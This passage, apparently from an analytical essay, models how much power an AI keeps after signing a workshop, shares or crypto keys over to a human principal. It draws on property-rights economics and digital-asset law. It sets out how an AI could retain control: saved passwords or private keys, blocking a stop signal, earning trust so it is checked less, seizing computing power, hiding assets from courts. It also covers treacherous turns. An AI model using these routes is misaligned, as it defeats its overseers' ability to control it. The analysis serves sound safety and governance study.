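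Odorović doubts that the law leaves the payoffs unchanged. If police officers enforce a speed limit because their superiors would punish them for failing to, she argues, it is hard to see why the superiors would punish them if there were no speed limit. In that case the law does change the officers' payoffs. One reply is that the superiors are players too, whose behaviour also depends on what they expect of others. But she points out that a full account would then need many levels of enforcement, which would make the model very complicated.

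Basu's payoffs support her worry about the enforcer's motives. When one citizen defects, the enforcer gets 2 for doing nothing and only 1 for enforcing, so he would let the defection go if he saw it before choosing. A workshop guard with these payoffs would look reliable in a year when nobody tried to break in, but would step aside the first time the AI tested him. Such a year is therefore poor evidence of a high p, and the principal would learn more by staging a few break-ins.

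Whether we describe the law as changing payoffs or expectations makes little difference to a power measure, because either way the law affects the AI by changing what other people do, and p reflects the result. People also sometimes fail to stop an intruder even when everyone agrees they should. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). The agents gained control over parts of those systems despite having no legal right to use them.

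### Whether effective control is a kind of property right

Economists and legal scholars have argued for decades about whether effective control of a thing gives someone a property right in it. *The property rights model* (Barzel, 2012) distinguishes economic rights from legal rights. A person's *economic* rights over a good are his expected ability to consume or exchange it, so an owner has weaker economic rights over something that thieves are likely to take. A person's *legal* rights are those the state assigns him. Barzel treats economic rights as what people ultimately want and legal rights as a means of getting them.

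This is close to what POWER measures, and an older definition of property rights by the economist Armen Alchian is even closer. *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights* (Hodgson, 2015) quotes Alchian's view that a person's property rights include the probability that his decision about a use will determine the use. For the AI in the workshop, that probability is 1 − p. If p is 0.9, the AI has a small property right, under Alchian's definition, in a workshop that belongs to somebody else.

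Hodgson thinks this is a misuse of the word. He calls control of a thing *possession* and reserves *property* for rights that a legitimate legal authority recognizes. Without this distinction, he points out, a thief who keeps the goods acquires a substantial property right in them. Cole and Grossman (2002), in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, likewise argue that some economists' definitions depart from what lawyers and judges mean, and that policies based on them could turn out badly. Allen (2015) replies that most of Hodgson's complaints are about names. Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, adds that both his kinds of rights are tools for analysing behaviour, not claims about what people ought to have.

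Hodgson seems right about the choice of words, since it would be odd to tell a principal that an intruder who gets in one time in ten owns a tenth of the workshop. But the value of 1 − p is the same whatever it is called. Hodgson also objects that Allen's definition of economic rights, the ability to freely exercise a choice, would apply to robots, but that is an advantage for anyone trying to measure an AI's power.

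Hodgson's other objection is more relevant to p. He argues that people often obey the law because they think it legitimate or moral, even when obeying is against their interests, so a theory based only on personal gains and losses will predict their behaviour badly. His main evidence is Tom Tyler's survey of several hundred people in Chicago. Hodgson reports that people's estimates of their chances of getting caught, and of the likely punishment, had relatively little effect on whether they complied, and that their sense of obligation mattered more. In another American survey he cites, 70% of adults agreed that a law must always be obeyed. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a guard will do, but it would be surprising if legitimacy made no difference.

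Under Barzel's approach, we would estimate p from what the guards and clerks gain by enforcing the title and what they risk by ignoring it. If Hodgson is right, that estimate may be too low for a title that people regard as fair, because some of them will defend it even when they lose by doing so, and too high for a title they regard as a sham. The two positions are now closer, since Barzel and Allen (2023) say in *Economic Property Rights* that economic rights depend on a person's legal and moral rights. According to Odorović, Basu also concedes in the end that a law can change people's preferences by making them feel guilty about breaking it.

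Legitimacy affects the AI's score only through other people. A guard who respects the principal's legal title is more likely to stop the AI, which raises p, the chance that an attempt by the AI would be stopped. Because p is conditional on the AI making an attempt, the AI's own respect for the title doesn't change it.

Respect for authority can also lower p. Hodgson cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a man posing as a scientist told members of the public to give another person electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but most participants were willing to give ones that seemed painful or dangerous. A guard who obeys whoever appears to be in charge will protect the principal's title against an obvious intruder, but may give access to an AI that can imitate the principal's voice.

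Hodgson also points out that an owner can offer property as security for a loan, while someone who only possesses it cannot. If a model includes a bank willing to lend to the AI as registered owner, signing the title away may therefore reduce the AI's power even at p = 0.

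## When a legal transfer leaves the AI with less power

Since a transfer of title lowers the AI's measured power only if it changes what the AI can do, anyone judging a particular transfer can ask these questions, in this order:

1. Does the AI keep access to the asset, for example through a password, a second account or a person who takes its instructions?
2. If it does, can the new owner notice a misuse, decide against it, and stop it without the AI's help?
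3. If the AI has lost access, can it retake the asset or build another?
4. Does a licence or management contract give control back to the AI?

The order saves work. An AI that keeps access to an asset nobody watches has lost nothing, whatever the contract says.

### Access that survives the deed

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) treat the ability to exclude others from using an asset as the owner's only right. The owner of a machine, for example, decides who works on it. If the AI's passwords still work after the transfer, the principal legally has this right but can't yet exercise it.

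Their example of a luxury yacht shows why exclusion matters. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board, and nothing to anybody else. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three people have to agree before anyone gains. An even split would give the chef only 80, so he doesn't bother to learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef gets 120, because the tycoon can lock the skipper out and find another one, which leaves only two people to split the 240. A principal may not be able to replace the AI so easily. If nobody else knows how to run the workshop, she can lock the AI out only by giving up the furniture, and she may put up with a good deal before she does that.

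Access can also give power to someone who owns nothing. Rajan and Zingales, in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that a firm can give people power by regulating who may use its critical resources, and that this sometimes works better than giving them ownership. An AI that is allowed to use the machines has this kind of power before and after the deed transfers ownership.

To remove the AI's power over an asset, the principal has to close every route to it. Closing four of the AI's five accounts leaves its POWER at 0.833, because the AI needs only one. She also has to change the locks. Asking the AI to delete its passwords isn't enough, because plain POWER still counts passwords the AI has forgotten. She can't exclude the AI from some assets once it has used them. If the workshop comes with a list of customers, for example, the AI can copy the list before the transfer and phone the customers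 afterwards, whoever owns the original.

### Noticing, objecting and stopping

Suppose the AI does keep access, so that the principal has to stop each misuse as it happens. Three things must then go right before the misuse takes effect, and the enforcement probability is their product:

p = (chance of noticing) × (chance of objecting, once she has noticed) × (chance of succeeding, once she has objected)

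Suppose the principal notices 95% of the AI's attempts to start the machines, objects to half of those she notices, and stops 95% of those she objects to. Then p is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.45, and the AI's POWER for a single attempt, 5/6 − p/3, is about 0.68. Even with excellent cameras and an excellent guard, the AI loses less than half of the power that enforcement could remove, because the principal objects to only half of the attempts she notices.

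Better cameras and a better guard would hardly help, because p is a product of probabilities and cannot exceed the smallest of them, the 0.5 chance of objecting. If noticing and stopping both became certain, p would rise only to 0.50 and POWER would fall only to 0.667. Raising the chance of objecting to 0.95 would raise p to 0.86 and lower POWER to 0.548.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) uses a similar breakdown for a region or operator that wants control of its AI data centres. It separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which requires the ability to observe the system, make and check decisions, and act on them.

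The average rate at which the principal objects can hide a gap in her control, as with a lock that covers only some products. If every attempt is noticed, every objection stops the attempt, and the principal objects to half of the attempts at random, POWER is 0.667. If she instead always objects to attempts on tables and crates but never to those on chairs or shelves, POWER is 0.75, because an AI that knows her habits can plan around them.

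The words "without the AI's help" matter most for the last factor. Suppose the principal's stop button sends its signal through software that the AI maintains, and the AI can block the signal. The best policy for any goal that needs a running lathe is to block the signal, so the button contributes nothing to p, however often it has worked. A switch that cuts the electricity at the street does contribute, as long as the AI doesn't also control the switch.

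*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) rules out this problem by assuming, in a footnote, that carrying out an owner's decision takes no special skill. It also assumes that so many subordinates are available that none can refuse or argue about terms. These assumptions are reasonable for a coal mine with many applicants, but not for a workshop that only the AI understands, because the principal has no one who could replace the AI.

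### Why an owner approves what she doesn't understand

An owner can have a 50% chance of objecting without being careless, as Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they hardly control, and the board may in turn approve whatever the executives propose.

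In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical at first. Some would be disastrous, so a principal who knows nothing about them would never pick one herself. Her best project would earn her B. With probability E, she learns what every project is worth, at a cost g(E) that rises with E. The agent learns this with probability e. If he does, he recommends the project he likes best, which earns the principal αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match.

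If the principal has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, she can accept the recommendation and expect αB, or refuse it and get nothing. She accepts. Her expected payoff is therefore

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g(E)

In the cases covered by the middle term, the agent makes the decisions even though she has the right to make them. She could overrule him at any time, but she has no idea what to propose instead.

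She can make these cases rarer by learning more, and it pays her to do so until another bit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)

Suppose B = 1, with an illustrative cost of E²/2, and the agent always knows what the projects are worth, so e = 1. Then E = 1 − α. If α is 0.5, she learns enough to judge half of the proposals, which is one way to get the 0.5 in the example above. If α is 0.9, she can judge only one in ten. With noticing and stopping still at 0.95, p is then 0.09 and the AI's POWER is 0.803.

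The more she trusts the AI, the less she checks and the more power it has. Checking less is reasonable given what she believes, because with α at 0.9, even the best amount of checking raises her expected payoff only from 0.900 to 0.905. But α has to be her estimate, and an AI can raise that estimate by behaving well for a year.

A principal checks less when she is overloaded. If she owns ten such workshops, and the cost depends on her total effort across all of them, then with α = 0.5 she can judge only one proposal in twenty at each, and the AI's POWER is 0.818. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal also investigates for less time when a product will soon be obsolete, and may not check at all if she trusts the agent enough. They suggest, without modelling it, that an agent might delay proposing a project she would dislike so that she has less time to investigate it, though the delay could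 also make her suspicious.

She can't count on the AI to make checking easier, either. In the same model, an agent under her authority gains from telling her something useful only if her informed choice would serve him better than the chance of getting his own way. If he nearly always knows what the projects are worth, he gains only if her favourite suits him almost as well as his own. A modeller therefore has to assume, when estimating the chance that she objects, that the AI will explain its plans as badly as suits its goal.

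The principal may also learn of a decision only after it has become costly to reverse. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the agent starts projects without asking and the principal can reverse them at a cost. She then reverses a project only if keeping it would lose her more than reversing it. If shutting down a production run costs her 10, and the AI's choice of product is worth 8 less to her than her own, she lets the run continue even though she would have preferred her own product.

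Aghion and Tirole suggest that an outsider could tell who really decides by counting how often the principal overrules the agent, but they warn that an agent who expects a refusal may not make the proposal at all. A year without a veto is therefore weak evidence that the AI is the one deciding. An auditor would learn more by secretly adding some bad proposals to the AI's and counting how many the principal rejects.

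In the model, the principal can always overrule the agent once she knows enough, which amounts to setting the chance of stopping it at 1. This leaves out an important case, because an owner who understands the AI's plans perfectly but can't shut off the machines has no more real authority than one who approves everything it proposes.

### Retaking the asset or building another

Suppose the principal has closed every account, and the AI's commands do nothing. The AI may still be able to undo the transfer. If the deed gives it an option to buy the workshop back for one coin, and the principal's staff would honour that option, the AI can restore its own access at any time. Its POWER is then 0.833 again when γ is close to 1, because a short delay has little effect.

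Or it can leave the first workshop alone and build a second. Suppose that rewards depend on what gets made, wherever that happens, that the principal keeps her workshop idle, and that each step of the model is a day. If the AI can certainly finish a new workshop after k days, then

POWER = 1/2 + γᵏ/3

With γ = 0.999, a delay of 100 days gives 0.802 and a delay of 1,000 days gives 0.623. The transfer delays the AI while it rebuilds, and the longer the rebuilding takes, the more power the AI loses.

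The principal's title doesn't help her with the second workshop, because she doesn't own it, and the police would have no reason to act unless the AI had done something wrong. A transfer would help if it included whatever the AI needs to build again, such as its money, its specialized tools or its contract with the only timber supplier in the district. The transfer doesn't need to include these things when the AI can't build a replacement anyway, as when it hands over the only deep-water berth in a harbour and the principal can keep the AI out.

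### Ownership as whatever the contract leaves over

A deed often comes with a contract. The principal takes title to the workshop but doesn't know how to run it, so she hires the AI as manager or licenses it to use the machines. We need to know what ownership adds to a contract to determine what power she still has.

Grossman and Hart define ownership as *residual control*. A contract can list specific rights, but nobody can foresee every situation, and the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't mention a second print run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more.

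On this view, the principal keeps every right over the workshop that she hasn't signed away. If the management contract lets the AI choose among the four products, she has signed away every choice in the POWER calculation. She still decides about a fifth product that nobody thought of, which could turn out to be valuable. A modeller can easily miss its value, though, because uses that nobody anticipated in the contract will probably be missing from the list of outcomes too.

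Foss and Foss (2000) object in *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* that this theory assumes perfect and costless enforcement. It treats an owner's rights over machines as fully protected, but contracts about people's investments in their own skills as impossible to enforce. They argue that an asset has many uses and features, and that monitoring all of them isn't worth the effort. They describe a mechanic who rents out cars. He could inspect every part for wear, but his time is valuable, so he leaves some wear unchecked, and drivers who won't have to pay for it drive less carefully. They report from experience that rental firms in Palermo don't charge for minor scratches.

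The objection does little to weaken Grossman and Hart's explanation of when one firm should buy another, because firms can usually rely on courts to remove a former owner who won't leave. It is decisive for the workshop, because assuming perfect enforcement means assuming p = 1, and p is what we are trying to find out. The objection also suggests that the principal's chance of noticing unauthorized use will vary a lot from one use to another. If she counts what leaves the loading bay, she will notice an unauthorized batch of tables, but she may not notice that the AI runs the lathe at night to make parts for something else. Foss and Foss quote the economist Harold Demsetz's point that people who can't exercise some rights rely more on substitutes for them, so if she blocks one unauthorized use, she should expect the AI to turn more to others.

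They also point out that a lease lasting as long as the asset itself may amount to ownership. The same calculation as for rebuilding shows how quickly a licence approaches that point. Suppose the AI has complete control of the machines for N days, after which the principal reliably shuts it out and leaves the workshop idle. Then

POWER = 1/2 + (1 − γᴺ)/3

With γ = 0.999 again, a licence for 1,000 days gives the AI a POWER of 0.711, and one for ten years gives 0.825, compared with 0.833 for permanent control. If the machines wear out after ten years, the principal will own only scrap metal when the ten-year licence ends.

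These results depend heavily on γ. Earlier calculations let γ approach 1, which was harmless when the AI needed only a few steps to switch products but would be misleading here. In that limit, neither a licence that ends nor a delay in rebuilding affects the score, even if the delay lasts a century. At γ = 0.999 per day, the weight on future rewards halves about every 693 days. A modeller should choose a value that fits the period the principal cares about and use it for both calculations.

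A licence can also cover only part of what the workshop does. Hart notes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that splitting residual control between several owners is sometimes more efficient. A principal might license the AI to make chairs and shelves and give a separate firm control of the locks. The guard lets through the commands that the licence covers, so p falls to 0 for chairs and shelves and stays the same for tables and crates.

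### Assets that exist because people recognize them

A thief can use a stolen lathe as well as its owner can, until somebody stops him. But he can't steal a shareholder's vote in the same way, because a vote has an effect only if other people count it. Similarly, a debt is worth something to a creditor because the debtor or a court will act on it, and the power to sell land depends on buyers and registrars accepting the seller's signature.

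The AI's command to the lathe works by default, so the principal has to notice, object and succeed in stopping it. But if the AI tries to vote shares that it has signed over, the vote doesn't count unless an official makes a mistake, and the principal doesn't have to do anything. A transfer of title can therefore remove the AI's power at once, as long as the officials act on the register.

Suppose a company's staff run the workshop, and the AI has no passwords but controls 60 of the company's 100 shares through a legally accepted arrangement. A majority of votes appoints the directors, who tell the staff what to make. The AI can therefore bring about any of the five outcomes, and its POWER is 0.833. It then transfers shares to the principal, who wants the workshop idle and has the other shareholders' support. Transferring the first nine shares doesn't change the AI's POWER, because 51 shares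 are still a majority. After the tenth, the AI has 50 shares and can no longer appoint the directors by itself. If the company secretary always counts votes by the register, the AI's POWER drops to 0.5.

If the AI stays on as manager, its power also depends on who receives the shares. Aghion and Tirole show that several owners who split the profits may monitor less in total than a single owner would, since each does all the work of their own checking but gets only part of the benefit. With the illustrative cost function used above and α = 0.5, a single owner judges 50% of proposals. With ten equal owners who each decide separately how much to check, the chance that at least one can judge a given proposal is only 31%.

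Many assets combine both kinds of power. The AI can operate the workshop's machines directly, but to sell the building it needs a buyer who believes it has the right to sell. Suppose it could use the proceeds to buy a fishing boat, which adds a sixth physical outcome. Before the transfer, its POWER is 6/7, or 0.857. After a transfer that leaves its passwords unchanged, the AI can still operate the machines, but buyers check the register and turn it away, so its POWER is 5/6, or 0.833. Unlike the loss from counting register entries as outcomes, this loss is real, because the AI can no longer get the boat.

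Transferring legal ownership does not always reduce the AI's power, even when that power depends on legal recognition. If the AI signs a debt over to someone else, the debtor may keep paying the AI until somebody tells him about the transfer. A principal who has just received votes from the AI can let it cast them again by signing a proxy form. Some digital assets, like the lathe and unlike the vote, are controlled by whoever can operate them, in this case the holder of a private key, regardless of who legally owns them.

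### Five transfers compared

The table shows the answers to the questions for five transfers. In each, the AI starts with full control of the five outcomes and a POWER of 0.833, and the principal wants the workshop idle. All the probabilities are invented for illustration, and POWER is calculated for a single attempt with γ close to 1.

| Transfer | Notice | Object | Stop | p | POWER afterwards |
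|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, with nobody watching | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0.833 |
| Title, with access revoked | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.517 |
| Title, with a contract that keeps the AI as manager | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.803 |
| Majority of shares, where the AI has no passwords | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.503 |
| Title to a workshop that the AI can rebuild | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.767 |

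When the principal revokes access, the lock checks every command, so noticing and objecting are automatic. The 0.95 allows for a one in twenty chance that she has overlooked an account. In the share transfer, the company secretary checks the votes and makes a mistake once in a hundred. The last row assumes that the AI has lost all access to the first workshop, so its probabilities concern the second. The principal may not hear about the second workshop, and if she does, she has no title to it and may not get much help in stopping the AI from using it.

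The management contract removes almost as little power as the bare deed, even though the principal in that row has good cameras and a good guard, because she can judge only one proposal in ten. If she hired an engineer who could judge nine in ten, p would be 0.81 and the AI's POWER would be 0.563, not far above the figure for revoked access. If the one account she overlooked when revoking access was certain to work, the AI's POWER would still be 0.833. The name of the transaction is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and someone assessing a real transfer would do better to start with the list of accounts than with the deed.

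## Digital assets and AI-run companies, where the law looks to control

A principal who receives title to a workshop can change its locks. She can't do the same with a cryptocurrency coin, because anyone who knows its private key, a secret number, can spend it. Some recent statutes treat the ability to spend such an asset much as older law treats possession of a physical object such as a lathe. Title and control should therefore coincide more often for a coin than for a workshop, but an AI that keeps a copy of the key can still spend a coin that the principal owns.

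### How a private key controls an asset

The secret number is called a *private key*. Software computes a matching *public key* from it, and nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the public key to the private one. A shared record of transactions, usually a *blockchain* that many computers maintain, lists each coin at an address derived from a public key. To spend a coin, its holder uses the private key to sign an instruction to move it to another address. The computers check the signature against the public key and add the transfer to the record, after which the old key can't move that coin. They don't check who sent the instruction or who legally owns the coin. As Bremner explains in *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, anyone can pay into an address, but only someone with the private key can take the asset out.

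An AI that delivers a lathe to its principal no longer has the lathe, but when it sends her a private key, a copy stays in its memory. The AI can delete that copy, but she can't confirm that it didn't save another elsewhere.

### What the statutes count as control

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that US states adopt, often with changes. Its 2022 amendments added Article 12, which covers digital assets of this kind. To have control of one, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all of its benefit, have the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control, and be able to show that she has these powers. A power can count as exclusive even when she shares it, so the principal can still have control if the AI and the principal each have a working copy of the key.

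English law traditionally divided personal property into things a person can possess, such as a lathe, and rights a person can enforce only by legal action, such as a debt. A crypto coin fits neither category. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which came into force in England and Wales in December 2025, allows a thing to be property even if it falls outside both. The Act's main provision, which Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes report on control of digital assets* quotes, doesn't define control or settle who owns a coin when two people know its key. According to the same article, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considers control the closest factual equivalent of possession for digital assets.

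Scotland has tied ownership to control more directly. The *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026* covers assets on electronic systems that keep an immutable record and use it to prevent anyone from spending the same asset twice. A person controls an asset if she can start a transfer of it within the system. Since 1 July 2026, the law has presumed that the person with control is the owner, unless somebody proves otherwise. Control also counts as physical possession in deciding whether someone has acquired ownership. An owner can therefore normally give away a digital asset in the same way as a physical object, by giving someone control of it and intending that person to own it.

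As the government introduced it, the Scottish Parliament's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill* (2025) counted only *exclusive* control as possession, meaning the sole ability to start transactions, according to Mondaq's *Taking control of your digital assets*. Several stakeholders objected that people often share control of digital assets, sometimes with others who don't own them. Bremner reports that the government came to see plain control as closer to possession of a physical thing, and the word "exclusive" doesn't appear in the Act.

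The change matters when an AI keeps a copy. The bill presumed that anyone with control had exclusive control, but proof of the AI's copy would have rebutted that presumption. The principal would then have lost the presumption that she was the owner, and arguably would never have received possession. Under the Act, she has control because she can start a transfer, even if the AI can too.

But other people with a copy of the key may also have control. The Law Society of Scotland, in *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill* (2026), warned that ownership may be in doubt whenever someone else can also use the asset, and that dropping "exclusive" could make this worse and lead to more litigation. In its earlier *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill Amendments to be Moved at Stage 2*, the Society had proposed that ownership would pass when the owner transferred exclusive control and intended to transfer ownership.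 That rule would have made ownership a better guide to the AI's power, because a gift would have been incomplete while the AI kept a working key. But a recipient could never be certain that she had become the owner, since nobody can prove that no copy exists.

### Sending the key or moving the coin

Suppose a firm in Scotland owns a valuable coin, and the AI that the firm runs holds the only copy of the coin's private key. The Act's presumption applies to a "person", and an AI is not currently a person in law, so the owner has to be somebody else. The coin is worth enough to pay any one of four suppliers to equip the workshop permanently for one product. If nobody spends it, the workshop stays idle. The AI can therefore bring about any of the usual five outcomes, and its POWER is 0.833. The firm now decides to give the coin to the principal, who wants to leave it unspent, and tells the AI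 to arrange the transfer.

In one version, the AI emails her the key and keeps a copy. She can now start a transfer, so she has control. The firm also intended her to own the coin, so title has probably passed. This is uncertain because the firm's AI can still start a transfer, so the firm could also claim control and rely on the same presumption.

The AI's POWER, measured straight after the email, is still 0.833, because the AI can still pay any of the four suppliers and the computers that maintain the record will accept its signature. This holds even if the principal plans to move the coin tomorrow, since the best policy for most reward functions spends it tonight.

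The copy also puts her title at risk. Someone who acquires a digital asset in good faith and for value becomes its owner under the Act, even if the person who transferred it wasn't. If the AI uses the coin to pay a supplier who suspects nothing, the supplier probably owns it. (A court might first have to decide who made the transfer, since the AI isn't a legal person.) Bremner points out that this is an exception in Scots law, where the owner of a stolen object can usually recover it from whoever has it. The principal could therefore lose ownership of a coin that the AI spent without authority, though she would still own a lathe that it used without authority.

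In the other version, the principal generates a new private key on her own device and gives the AI only the matching address, and the AI sends the coin there. This meets the Act's definition of a transfer within the system, because the sender loses the ability to move the coin and someone else gains it. Title passes as before, but now only she has control. If she leaves the coin unspent, the AI's POWER falls to 0.5 and its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to zero.

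Plain POWER would count typing the new key by luck as something the AI can do, as it does with a deleted password, so the modeller should allow only policies that depend on what the AI has observed. A Bitcoin private key has 256 bits, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. An AI making a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁸ of finding it. Persistence therefore barely helps against a new key, although it would get an intruder past a guard who stops 99% of attempts within minutes.

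The weak point is how the principal creates and stores the key. If she asks the AI to generate it, they both hold a copy again. If there is a one in twenty chance that the AI can read her device, p is 0.95 and POWER is 0.517. If she later gives the AI the new key to manage her money, its POWER returns to 0.833, although she is still the owner.

### A company owned by humans and run by AIs

A principal may want an AI to use assets without giving it unlimited access to her own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new legal entity for this, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or *A-corp*, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Their main aim is to make it possible to identify the AI and the human behind an action when software agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish.

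If the workshop belonged to an A-corp, the A-corp would hold title to the machines, and the principal would own the A-corp. At the start, she would give an AI manager a digital certificate and a private key with what the proposal calls "owner" permissions. Despite the name, these permissions wouldn't make the AI the owner, but they would let it spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also issue revocable tokens with limited permissions to other AIs, allowing one to inspect the accounts and another to spend up to $100.

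A public registry would list the A-corp's public keys and, if lawmakers wished, the limits on each agent's authority. A bank could check an instruction against the registry in a fraction of a second and refuse anything outside those limits. Any action that carried the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's own, even if a junior AI had misused its token, and any action without it would not.

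This arrangement has an advantage over a coin on a blockchain, where nobody can cancel a key. If the registry lets the principal replace the company's public key with one whose private counterpart the AI has never held, any copies the AI kept of the old key stop working wherever people check the registry. Arbel and colleagues say that A-corps don't need blockchain technology and probably shouldn't use it.

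Where nobody checks the registry, revocation has no effect:

| What the AI is using | What someone or something checks | Does revocation stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's bank account | The registry | Yes |
| Machines connected to the registry | The registry | Yes |
| Machines that accept an old password | The password | No |
| The company's coins on a blockchain | The coin's private key | No |
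| A seller who asks no questions | Nothing | No |

An AI that uses an old password to run a company's lathe overnight has performed no legal act for the company, but it has still made tables. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the converse point that limits on the resources an agent can reach don't settle the legal authority under which it acts. A principal needs to deal with authority and access separately.

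Even a small chance that each seller is careless matters, because the AI needs only one to sell to it. Suppose it has lost its certificate but can still operate the machines, and lacks only timber. Ten merchants sell timber, and each independently checks the registry with probability 0.9. The AI's POWER is then 0.717, as with ten attempts to get past a guard. If each merchant checks with probability 0.99, all ten refuse 90% of the time and POWER is 0.532. This supports the case that Arbel and colleagues make for legal mandates. They expect some sellers to prefer anonymity and others to avoid looking closely, and they suggest making a business that fails to verify an AI jointly liable for the harm the AI causes.

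### Whether taking an AI's resources disciplines it

Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AI managers as well as their human owners. Their argument rests on the "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an AI needs resources whatever its goals, above all computing power, because it can't run without it. An A-corp that harms someone may have to pay damages, which leaves less for its managers' goals. A competent manager will therefore avoid the harm, even if obeying the law isn't one of its goals, and will give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals. Managers that get this wrong will run their companies out of money, so competition should gradually remove them. The argument assumes only that AIs act in ways that promote their goals, not that they have feelings or fear punishment.

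This argument is about what AIs will do, so it doesn't show that an A-corp makes them less powerful. Damages, like fines, lower an AI manager's POWER only if they take something the manager needs. Setting up the A-corp may well raise the manager's POWER by giving it access to credit, contracts and staff.

The threat of seizure is also strongest against the AIs with the most assets. Suppose a fraud would bring an A-corp 40, which its managers could hide at a blockchain address that no court can reach, but would carry a 50% chance that a court seizes everything else the company has. A company with assets of 1,000 would expect to lose 460 and so has good reason to stay honest, while one with assets of 10 would expect to gain 35. Arbel and colleagues note that customers may refuse high-stakes deals with A-corps too poor to cover the damage, but that would push AI managers to build up larger reserves.

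The hidden 40 shows another limit, which is that a court can order a bank to hand over a balance but can't take a coin without the private key or the cooperation of someone who has it. The Law Society of Scotland noted that the Scottish bill contained no provisions on debt enforcement. Arbel and colleagues recognize that agents who share a goal might shift assets between them to avoid seizure. They give the example of twins who are both satisfied if either gets what she wants, so one gives everything to the other before the court can take it. They propose treating such agents as one, but someone must first notice that the agents share a goal.

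The thesis also depends on an AI having to buy its computing power. If a model copied itself to a hidden server, Arbel and colleagues argue, the copy would be like DNA in a test tube until someone ran it. Sellers of computing power would prefer to deal with an A-corp because a court can enforce its contracts. But an AI may be able to take computing power that it can't buy, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. Either possibility weakens this constraint on the AIs that people most need to restrain.

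### Treacherous turns and gradual disempowerment

An AI with harmful goals might behave well for years, until it is strong enough to pursue them openly. Researchers call this a *treacherous turn*, and an A-corp could hasten one by helping the AI collect resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs with such goals would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. An A-corp would bring their wealth into a legal system that can monitor and confiscate it, and can dissolve the company. It would also give them a lawful way to pursue their goals, so they would gain less by going rogue. Other A-corps that profit from the legal order would have reason to defend it. Humans could also check AI managers with the tools those managers develop to check their subordinates.

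Arbel and colleagues don't claim that this solves the problem alone, and visibility does seem to help, since a court can't confiscate a fortune it doesn't know about. But an AI that is waiting to act will choose a time when confiscation is likely to fail. The appeal of a lawful path also depends on the human owner. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that she may not want to let the AI spend company money on its own projects, and could take the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that she might instead pay a successful AI manager a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. The managers of the other A-corps may be copies of the same model. They also accept that copies can share goals, in which case the other managers might join the rogue AI instead of stopping it.

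*Gradual disempowerment* could happen without a sudden betrayal. If A-corps do well, AIs could come to run much of the economy while humans lose influence step by step. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, perhaps as a basic income. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, limit an A-corp's size according to its record, or require developers to train models in varied ways so that the models don't all end up with the same goals.

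The point about taxes is a good answer to the worry about inequality, but it concerns who receives the income more than who makes the decisions. A million people could own shares in A-corps and live comfortably on the dividends without being able to judge anything the managers propose. The political remedies would do more to limit the managers' power, provided officials can enforce them against companies the economy depends on.

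## Which moments to compare when an AI builds something and hands it over

The workshop calculations so far began with an AI that already controlled the workshop. If the AI instead builds the workshop and then hands it over, it gains power and later gives some of it up, so whether the whole project counts as a gain or a loss depends on which moments we compare.

Suppose a landowner offers the AI a site. If the AI doesn't start building, the offer lapses and the site stays empty for good. We count an empty site as the same outcome as an idle workshop, so doing nothing leaves the AI with one outcome and a POWER of 0.5. Building gives it the usual five outcomes and raises its POWER to 0.833. The AI then transfers the workshop to the principal, whose guard stops an unauthorized use with probability 0.9, and the AI's POWER falls to 0.533.

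### Three scores for one project

If we add up every change in POWER, up or down, the project scores 0.333 + 0.300, or 0.633. If we count only increases, it scores 0.333. If we compare the final state with never having built, it scores 0.033.

A principal deciding whether to insist on the transfer needs the 0.300, the difference between the AI keeping the workshop and giving it up. Someone deciding whether to let the project go ahead needs the 0.033. They also need the 0.333 and how long it lasts, because the AI could misuse the workshop on any day before the handover.

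The choice matters more if a designer subtracts the score from the AI's reward. Suppose the AI earns 0.5 for building the workshop and another 0.2 for handing it over, while doing nothing earns it zero:

| Score subtracted | Build and keep | Build and hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| Increases only | 0.167 | 0.367 |
| Final state against never building | 0.167 | 0.667 |

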